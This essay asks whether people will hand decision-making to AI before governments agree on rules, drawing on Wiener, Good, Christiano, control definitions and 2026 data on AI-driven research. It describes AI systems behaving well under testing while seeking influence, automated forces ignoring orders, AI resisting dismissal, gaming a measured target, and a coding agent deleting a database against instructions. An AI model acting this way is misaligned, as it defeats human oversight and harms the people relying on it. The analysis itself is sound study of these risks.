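# Will humanity hand control to AI before world leaders agree how to govern it?

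## The question and the ideas behind it

The claim that humanity will hand control to artificial intelligence (AI) is a forecast about how people and their institutions will behave. In this forecast, companies, governments, armies and ordinary users will pass so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer steer those systems or take the decisions back, and this will happen before the world's governments agree on rules. The handover can be gradual and doesn't require humans to lose a war against machines. For example, a ministry, a bank and a hospital could each leave a few more decisions to software because it is quick and usually right, until nobody can end the arrangement without consequences they would find unacceptable.

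The claim rests on four premises:

1. AI will become able to make most of the important decisions that people now make.
2. Institutions will let it make them.
3. The transfer will be hard to undo.
4. All of this will happen before governments agree on effective rules.

The whole claim needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the whole claim about 41% (0.8⁴). So a person can find every premise likely and still think the claim is probably false.

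The first premise, which is about technology, requires only that AI be good enough that the people in charge would rather use it, even if it isn't wise or better than the best human judge or general. They might still not use it, since a country could keep insisting on human judges long after software wrote better judgments. But institutions can hand over control one task at a time, without ever making a single decision to hand it all over. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that each act of delegation can be rational even though together they separate people's formal authority from the control they have in practice.

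The premise about undoing the transfer matters more than its place in the list suggests. If people could easily take decisions back, late rules would do little harm, because governments could watch what went wrong and then legislate. The deadline exists only because the change might be permanent. The rules also have to be effective. Leaders can sign a declaration that changes nothing, while a few governments with leverage over the companies that train the most capable systems might achieve a good deal without a global treaty. *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) describes how everyone with such leverage denies having it. AI companies say only the government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both say a race with China prevents them from stopping. Rhodes regards this helplessness as a myth. Such rivalry supports the second, third and fourth premises,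 so if it eased, all three would weaken.

Whether humanity will hand control to AI and whether it should are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Proof that AI would govern well wouldn't be evidence that a handover will happen. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, combines the two questions when defining "handoverism", a word that spread through Silicon Valley in 2026, as the idea that humanity "will, or should" hand control of its future to AI. An older survey of experts, Elon University's *Future of Human Agency*, also combines them: 44% said they "hope or expect" that by 2035 the design of smart machines will let people easily control most decisions made with the machines' help, but the figure doesn't show how many were only hoping. The same person can answer the two questions differently. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes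 an employee of a large AI company who said that rule by a superintelligent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other. Someone else could want that outcome and think governments will never allow it.

### The terms

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software or machines. When a chatbot drafts a letter, a person still has to send it, but an agent can find the address, send the letter, read the reply and move the money. Agents matter so much to the second premise because they can take all these steps themselves, and a person may look at the result only afterwards, if at all.

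Alignment is the degree to which a system's aims and conduct match what its developers or users intend. A very capable system can still be poorly aligned. For example, if a hospital told such a system to shorten the waiting list, the system might remove patients from the list rather than help the hospital treat them sooner.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work. None of the four premises mentions it, and a society could lose control of its decisions to much less capable systems. But superintelligence would immediately make the first premise true. The usual account of how it might arrive soon is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Teslo reports that many people in San Francisco discuss this as perhaps only a few months away. She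 had lived there for three weeks, so her report is good evidence that people there talk this way, but rather weak evidence that their timing is right. If they are right, the fourth premise becomes much easier to believe, because governments take longer than a few months to negotiate an agreement.

### Wiener, Good and Christiano

The worry is much older than the technology. Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked a comfortable belief of the time, that a machine contains only what its makers put into it, so they can change its course whenever they like.

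He pointed to programs that played checkers. Such a program kept a record of past games and from time to time stopped playing to recompute how much weight to give each feature of a position, such as pieces won or freedom to move. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could clearly outplay its programmer.

Wiener allowed that people may eventually understand any machine they build, but the machine may finish its task long before they do, and by then criticism is too late to correct anything. An off switch helps only if the operator learns in time that something is wrong. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients may have sound muscles but cannot stand because they get no signal of where their limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six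 months earlier. He concluded that if people cannot interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Researchers began calling this the alignment problem decades later.

The checkers program is weaker evidence than Wiener took it to be, because its programmer could still turn it off when he could no longer predict or beat it, and he lost only a game. Still, speed alone can make oversight useless, even without superior intelligence. Wiener expected the human brain to stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, so on his account people could lose the ability to correct machines well before machines could make most decisions well. He added that trouble arises whenever two controllers work together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He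 was thinking of the individual scientist and the slow course of science, but a treaty conference and a software company also work on very different time scales.

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

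This is the original form of recursive self-improvement, and its last step is less certain than it looks. Suppose each machine designs a successor that works 10% faster. If each improvement takes about as much work as the last, the rounds get shorter and shorter. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the rounds get longer and there is no explosion. Good's definition doesn't determine which will happen.

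Good's 1965 paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had expected intelligent machines to offer useful political and economic suggestions, and thought they would need to, to make up for the unemployment and overpopulation they would cause. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, notes that people who quote the famous 1965 passage usually drop its ending. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat takes this to mean that Good did not believe people would know how to control the machine, so they would have to ask it.

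His confidence did not last. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. In 1998 he wrote a short biography of himself for an award ceremony. Nobody read it out there, but Barrat later obtained a copy from Good's assistant. In it Good suspected that "survival" in his old opening line should now read "extinction", because international competition means people cannot prevent the machines from taking over. That is close to the fourth premise, although Good stated it in one sentence and did not argue for it. In 1965 he had also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen.

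Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tried to describe how a society gets from useful machines to powerless people, which neither Wiener nor Good had done in any detail. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) sets out a failure with a slow part and a sudden part, both of which assume that researchers fail to solve alignment. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like the stock picture of catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, though he expected something closer to that if progress came very fast.

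The slow part begins with trial and error, which works well on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can test a hundred ways of getting Bob to vote for Alice and keep the ones that work, but such tests won't help Bob find out whether he should vote for her. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap by making the first kind of task far easier. Police forces drive down reported crime, companies drive up profit, legislators look as if they are solving problems, and over time each measure becomes a worse guide to what people wanted. People notice and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the whole system becomes too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and the fixes themselves require automated trial and error aimed at yet another measure. Because people really are getting richer, educated opinion divides over whether anything is wrong. States that slow down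 fall behind economically and militarily. There may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The sudden part concerns systems that seek influence. Training favors systems that perform well, and a system that wanted influence would have good reason to perform well while people were testing it. Christiano wrote that he didn't know how often training would produce such a system. If it happened often, these systems would keep appearing useful and harmless until a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster set off so many failures at once that people couldn't recover. He also described a quieter ending, in which military leaders issue an order, their largely automated forces ignore it, and the leaders discover that they have authority in name only.

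In a later interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano argued that a society could not simply reverse course once it had delegated its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. It would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI employees would together be strong enough to stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. This is the strongest form of the third premise, but it assumes delegation on an enormous scale and gives little indication of how reversible delegation would be before that point.

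Christiano gave reasons for his scenario, but remarked that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely to be right. Many people who worry about AI have since come to favor the slow version. Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, for example, ranks sudden rebellion among the least likely scenarios and a gradual, voluntary surrender of decisions as far more probable. This ranking is only informed opinion, based on a podcast conversation with two founders of an AI security firm. The underlying disagreement is over whether people can keep fixing bad measures as fast as AI systems exploit them, which would prevent Christiano's slow decline from starting.

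### The dispute of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the argument reached a general audience. On 23 September Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act at once rather than wait for another warning shot. In October the essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea that putting aligned AI in charge might serve human interests best, and in November Teslo answered that even the optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Five days after her essay, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told his followers on X that everyone thinking about AI needed to know the word "handoverism". Near the end of the month Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams (2026) disputed his denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe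 him*. On 1 December the physicist Will Marshall warned readers of TIME magazine, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty* (Marshall, 2026), that the world is approaching a point where key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. The word "sovereignty" shifts the question from product safety towards who rules. According to Fišić (2026), in *Ljudska rasa nije spremna za dolazak superinteligencije* (Croatian for "The human race is not ready for the arrival of superintelligence"), Marshall believed, at least in June, that people must begin to imagine a world in which humans and AI systems coexist and neither controls the other. That would rule out a handover, but it would also give up the control over AI that most opponents of a handover want to keep.

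## What it means to be in control and to hand control over

Engineers define control as making an output, such as the temperature of an office, behave in a desired way by adjusting an input, such as the heating. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, find this too narrow for thinking about what AI could do to a society. A teacher can be in control of a class, and a party in control of a country, without having a simple input like the heating to adjust. Definitions of this kind also leave out who chose the desired output and why.

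They propose instead that people are in control when they can choose realistic goals whose success is "not a foregone conclusion" and can count on reaching them. They shorten this to the ability to "set and get goals". Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. A lottery winner wasn't in control either, because she couldn't count on winning again. Power over things isn't enough, since a farmer who has a great harvest but can't cook will still go hungry.

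Chin and colleagues think being in control requires four things, which a delivery company can illustrate. The company must be able to set its goals and change them later. It needs a working loop in which it finds out where its trucks are, decides what to do about the late ones, and acts. It needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A firm with no spare trucks, for example, may lose control on an icy morning. Finally, its drivers must roughly share its goals.

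On this account, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, a court could receive so much fake evidence written by AI that its judges can't tell what is true, even though no AI system has any authority there. Chin and colleagues conclude that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and that this kind of loss has existed for a long time.

 

The drawback of this breadth is that the framework covers both the permanent end of self-government and an airline chatbot that gave out discounts against company policy.

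A narrower sense of control works better for the question of a handover. People control an AI system if they can set its goals, see what it does, and stop it or reverse its actions without unacceptable harm or expense. Delegation means letting the system decide while people keep a workable way to review its decisions and end the arrangement. It becomes a handover when people can no longer end it without such harm or expense, whether they chose that or drifted into it. In a takeover, AI systems gain control against the wishes of the people responsible for them. Either a handover or a takeover can lead to loss of control, which means that people can't get control back.

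Control also differs from alignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues argue in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) that alignment with the developer's aims is sufficient for control but not necessary, because good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned system. But alignment may not be sufficient. If a developer intended a system to govern forever, a perfectly aligned system would do so, and nobody could remove it afterwards.

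### How official and research bodies define the loss

The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by an international group of experts, has changed its definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition defined it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes the 2026 edition, in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and bases its scheme for emergencies on the distinction between costly and impossible. A government that could regain control by shutting down data centers its hospitals depend on would face a terrible choice, but it would have no choice if regaining control were impossible.

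The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily use to comply with the EU's AI Act, sets a much lower bar for loss of control. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the loss to last.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, use a real incident to show how much the choice of definition matters. A coding agent wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The incident fits the EU definition because the user failed to direct the agent reliably. It doesn't fit the 2025 report's definition, because regaining control of the agent was simple.

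Stix and colleagues then made their own scale. They went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, and could estimate the economic cost of only 12. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, below a threshold of about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. The scale has separate axes for severity and persistence, but the researchers used the same economic estimate for both.

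That measurement works better for blackouts and pandemics than for a handover. A country could grow richer every year while losing the ability to govern itself, and an estimate of economic damage would not show that loss. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, also treats loss of control as a matter of degree. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the institute defines it by whether the operator can still prevent or constrain unwanted outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state. The institute's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out warning levels up to 5, where corrective measures no longer work, and predicts that the loss will emerge gradually rather than all at once. A graded scale can register a slow handover early, but it can also count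 nearly anything as a loss of control. *Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that a chatbot slipping past one of its guardrails technically qualifies.

Most of these definitions describe a system that breaks through its constraints, whereas in a handover people loosen the constraints themselves. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) emphasizes handover, arguing that control "is not taken; it is given away". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both scenarios in which people passively cede control and those in which AI systems actively undermine it. Uuk and colleagues trace the same distinction to the International AI Safety Report. In the passive version, competition and trust lead people to leave important decisions to AI, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for effective oversight to be practical. Their review of 19 studies excludes this version,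 so its conclusion that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible" concerns something close to takeover and is not evidence for or against a handover.

The word "delegated" is also ambiguous. Uuk and colleagues describe four kinds of control identified by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control a system follows orders literally, under implicit control it applies common sense to them, and under what they call intention-based control it works out what the person probably wants. Under delegated control it acts on what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. Yampolskiy regards full delegation as a loss of control. But an employer who lets a gardener plant whatever she thinks he would like has not handed over control of the garden as long as he can dismiss her.

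### Formal and effective authority

A person can keep the right to decide and still decide very little. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. They were writing about companies and governments. In a company, for example, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate it, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose.

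In their model, a boss and a subordinate choose among projects that look identical until somebody investigates. Some projects are bad enough that an ignorant boss won't pick one blindly. The boss learns the truth with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss knows, she picks her favorite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it, which gives her αB on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well his choice serves her. If neither knows, nothing happens. Her expected gain is

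u = EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where g(E) is what investigating costs her.

The subordinate has real authority when he learns the truth and the boss does not. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the boss's chance of learning the truth and e is the subordinate's. If E is 10% and e is 90%, the subordinate's choice prevails in 81% of cases and the boss's in 10%, although she could overrule him in every case.

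The formula also shows why she might stop checking the subordinate's work, since she gains less from checking when he is better informed and better aligned. A small increase in E brings her B(1 − αe) per unit of E, before subtracting the cost. That gain is 0.19B when α and e are both 0.9, and falls to about 0.02B when both are 0.99.

In the model this is good management, since an uninformed boss does better by accepting the proposal than by guessing. But the boss in the model knows α, and with an AI system α is the number people are least sure of. Checking the system's work is one of the main ways to estimate α, so an office that stops checking because the system seems trustworthy loses evidence about whether it is.

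Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" in a stronger sense than the everyday one, to mean that the boss gives the subordinate the formal right to decide, possibly irrevocably. She loses control over the choice because she can no longer overrule him, but knowing this makes him work harder at finding good projects. For a single decision, this is already close to a handover of control.

### Five questions

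These distinctions suggest a test for any arrangement between people and an AI system:

1. Who sets the goal, and can they change it later?
2. Who sees the decision?
3. Who can veto it before it takes effect?
4. Who can reverse it afterwards?
5. What does it cost to end the arrangement?

An answer counts only if the person could do the thing in practice, in the time available. The fifth question separates delegation from handover, and the other four help locate the weakness. People will disagree about which downsides are acceptable, and the test doesn't determine which ones are.

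| Case | Sets the goal | Sees the decision | Can veto it | Can reverse it | Cost of ending it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Crew | Crew, on the instruments | Crew, by disconnecting it | Crew, given height and time | Flying by hand |
| Trading algorithm | Firm | Firm, mostly afterwards | Firm, through limits it sets beforehand | Firm can trade back, at a new price | Small for one firm |
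| Coding agent | User | User, if watching | User, if quick enough | User, with a backup | Doing the work another way |
| Diella | Albanian government | Officials | Officials | Officials | Some embarrassment |
| Official who signs everything | Ministry | Official, on paper | Official, on paper | Ministry, if somebody notices | Depends on who could still do the work |
| People that binds itself | Voters, once | Perhaps everyone | Nobody | Nobody | No price is enough |

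Being in control doesn't require approving every act. An autopilot constantly makes small corrections that no pilot reviews individually. The crew is still in control because it can notice a wrong heading and take over. If pilots forgot how to fly by hand, they could still disconnect the autopilot, but doing so would be far more dangerous.

Whether the trading algorithm is under control depends on whose control is meant. One firm can switch its program off in a moment, though it keeps whatever the program has bought. A regulator who wanted every firm to switch off at once might find that the market no longer worked without the programs. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so each firm could control its algorithm while the country had lost control of its market.

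In the database incident, the user had vetoed any changes in advance, but the agent made them anyway. Stopping an agent doesn't restore the data, so without a backup the harm may be irreversible. Still, the user had not handed over control, because they could dismiss the agent the same afternoon.

Diella is probably the least clear handover of the six, though it looks like the clearest. In 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the AI system, which has a computer-generated face, the title of minister and put it in charge of public procurement, at least in name. When Rama presented a new model of centralized purchasing, he said that technology would support every step but humans would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. Diella presented the model in a video message, the news site 24 ore reports in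 *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* describes bringing AI into procurement as still a target for the economy minister.

So Diella has a title and little or no effective authority. Critics accuse the people behind it of corruption. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls it a smokescreen for a scheme to divert public money. 24 ore, in *OCCRP*, citing the investigative journalists' network of that name, reports that the agency that created Diella is under investigation for rigged tenders and for working with a criminal group. If the accusations are right, an AI minister is useful to corrupt officials because it doesn't decide anything but can be given the credit or the blame.

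The official who signs every recommendation is in the opposite position, with full formal authority but perhaps no effective authority. Her record alone can't show whether she has any. She might read each file carefully and agree every time because the system is very good, or she might have 400 files to sign in an eight-hour day, which leaves 72 seconds for each. One way to find out is to include some clearly wrong recommendations and count how many she signs. Even if she signs them all, the ministry may not have handed over control. It can end the arrangement next month if it still employs people who could do the assessments, but it may not be able to if it let them go years ago and the files keep coming.

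The hardest case is a country whose people vote, freely and fairly, to let an AI system govern forever, with no later vote to revoke the decision. The vote might make this handover of control legitimate, but it would still be a handover. Casting the vote may be the greatest exercise of control in the country's history, but afterwards nobody could change the system's goals. Chin and colleagues count the inability to reset goals as a way of losing control, even for those who chose the goals themselves. People do bind themselves with constitutions, but most constitutions allow amendments, and human judges and soldiers enforce even the clauses that don't. A later generation can persuade or replace those people, but it couldn't do the same with an AI system that enforced its own mandate.

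### Low influence now and permanent loss later

The vote to bind a country forever also shows that people can have a great deal of influence today and none tomorrow. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the two things separate symbols. H_agency(t) stands for effective human influence at time t, from 0 (none that means anything) to 1 (strong influence). Q_agency is the probability that people avoid permanently losing that influence, given some specified hazardous process F, such as a long series of transfers of authority to AI. In their notation,

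Q_agency = P(not E_agency | F), so P(E_agency | F) = 1 − Q_agency

where E_agency is the permanent loss itself.

Human influence and the chance of keeping it can move in opposite directions. If a country let an AI system run its power grid for a week during an emergency, human influence over the grid would be low, but the engineers could take over again afterward. In another country, parliament might overrule its AI advisers every week while the universities stopped training anyone who could replace them. Influence there would be high, but the chance of keeping it might be poor. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people routinely delegate while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules. A low Q_agency also doesn't show that the loss has already happened, since it is only an estimate of what will happen.

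They also split the total probability of an existential outcome, by which they mean extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment:

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

Here E is any of the three outcomes and C is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused through AI. The first term is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that one of the outcomes follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and that one of the outcomes would follow in 20% of such cases. The first term is then 2%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total is 7%, and a forecaster who counted only catastrophes would miss most of it. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, belongs mainly in the second term.

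Sienicki and Sienicki estimate none of these quantities, and they describe H_agency as shorthand without a calibrated scale, so nobody can yet say that a country's H_agency has fallen from 0.8 to 0.6. Distinguishing H_agency from Q_agency still helps in judging evidence. Figures on how many decisions people leave to AI today bear on H_agency, but they can't establish the premise that the transfer will be hard to undo, which concerns Q_agency.

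### Control by a few people

Suppose only the head of a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models of its time) could direct the AI systems that ran the economy, the police and the army. By most of the official definitions, humanity would not have lost control. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires systems to be outside anyone's control, and the company head would control these. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's point of view, and this developer would still have control. The EU code mentions concentration of power among the examples companies should consider when they identify risks, but it doesn't include it in loss of control.

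This view has some merit, because the person in charge would still be human, and other people could persuade him, bargain with him or outlive him. His successor might give some of the power back. For everyone else, though, the answer to each of the five questions would be a stranger. Earlier rulers needed soldiers and tax collectors who could refuse to cooperate, and this one would not. H_agency doesn't resolve the matter, because Sienicki and Sienicki leave open how influence is distributed among people, so the same value could describe a democracy with a weak parliament or a tyranny under an attentive ruler.

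The most sensible answer seems to be that some humans would have kept control of AI, while humanity would have lost control of its future. That would not fulfil the forecast of a handover to AI, but it would not be a good outcome for most people. It also creates a problem for policy, because giving one office very tight control over AI makes a handover less likely but a dictatorship more likely.

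The ruler might not keep his control for long, either. Like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model, he would face more decisions than he could investigate, and running a whole country would make the problem far worse. He could own every system and keep the right to overrule it, yet still spend his days approving what the systems propose.

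## How much is already left to AI systems

Researchers at frontier AI companies are already much like the boss in Aghion and Tirole's model. They hand more work to AI agents every month, and the agents now run many more hours a day than the researchers work. Their case matters more than most because they use AI systems to build later ones, so a mistake nobody catches could end up in the models hospitals and ministries use.

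### Faster progress at Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, investigate whether the company's progress was speeding up and how much of the speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR didn't try out the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

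Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many standard tests into one score for each model. METR found that these scores, including those of unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

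The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. To explain that lower figure, METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do. METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

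All these figures concern well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. Choosing which experiments to run is much harder to grade, and AI could be improving at it more slowly. Still, METR doesn't seem to have just confirmed its own expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

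The cause is less certain than the speedup. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

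Outsiders can't settle this disagreement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That is sensible, and if AI really is speeding up research this much, the details might also be dangerous in other hands. But without them, the public has to rely on METR's judgment.

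The public has also been getting a more reassuring picture than the company had. Anthropic's public report in August estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below double and added that the speedup might plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, and the public learned of this assessment only in November.

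Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the redacted evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much faster the researchers must be working if AI has doubled the overall pace. Her argument has three steps:

1. A model's capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so the growth rates of the two add up. If compute grows no faster than before, better methods must supply all the extra speed. Suppose they used to supply a fraction s of the growth. To double the total, they must now improve 1 + 1/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is one half and 2.5 times if s is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.
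2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times compute. To go k times as fast with the same compute, labor must increase k² times, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labor. After several months of this, Cotra guesses, the increase must be about tenfold.

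Anthropic's employees said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. However, that figure is an average from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's result also depends heavily on overall progress being twice as fast. If s is one half and overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, the first two steps give about 2.6 instead of 9.

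A speedup in research does not necessarily lead to further speedups, and Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not show that it would. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but as only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. In his view, the doubling refutes those who thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent even that much of a speedup. Such a shortage could still occur later.

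People at Anthropic still make the main decisions. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understood AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. Researchers there described early signs that this might soon change. By Anthropic's count, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. In one case, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy it. Anthropic's count relies partly on ratings that Claude generated.

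### Half-day tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how often agents completed tasks delegated by the company's researchers without anyone stepping in. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated each would have taken a person. In October, agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

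The agents probably improved, but researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, and that change alone could raise the figures. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Suppose a team gave its agents one monitoring task for every nine coding tasks in March, and equal numbers of each in October. Their overall success rate would rise from about 30% to 52% even if the agents had not improved.

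"Without anyone stepping in" also describes only what happened during the task. A researcher might have checked the result line by line afterwards, or just glanced at it. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of nearly 46 hours per researcher per day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent her whole workday reviewing would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour the agents ran. Much of that time may need no review, such as when an agent watches a training run that goes well, but a researcher with other work to do can't follow everything her agents do.

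OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), an earlier report in the same series, gives a better idea of what people were still doing. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. OpenAI said that people still set research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy systems. The report's success rates came from an AI classifier and exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine.

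The division between human ideas and machine labor may not last. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) One researcher had "no confidence" that people would remain better than AI at coming up with ideas.

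### A whole research project

Agents do much worse when they have to carry a research project from the first idea to the finished result. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested this with InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarizes the first results. The agents had to beat a strong existing method by inventing a new technique for post-training, the stage that refines a model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

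The two models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the human paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar running times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to.

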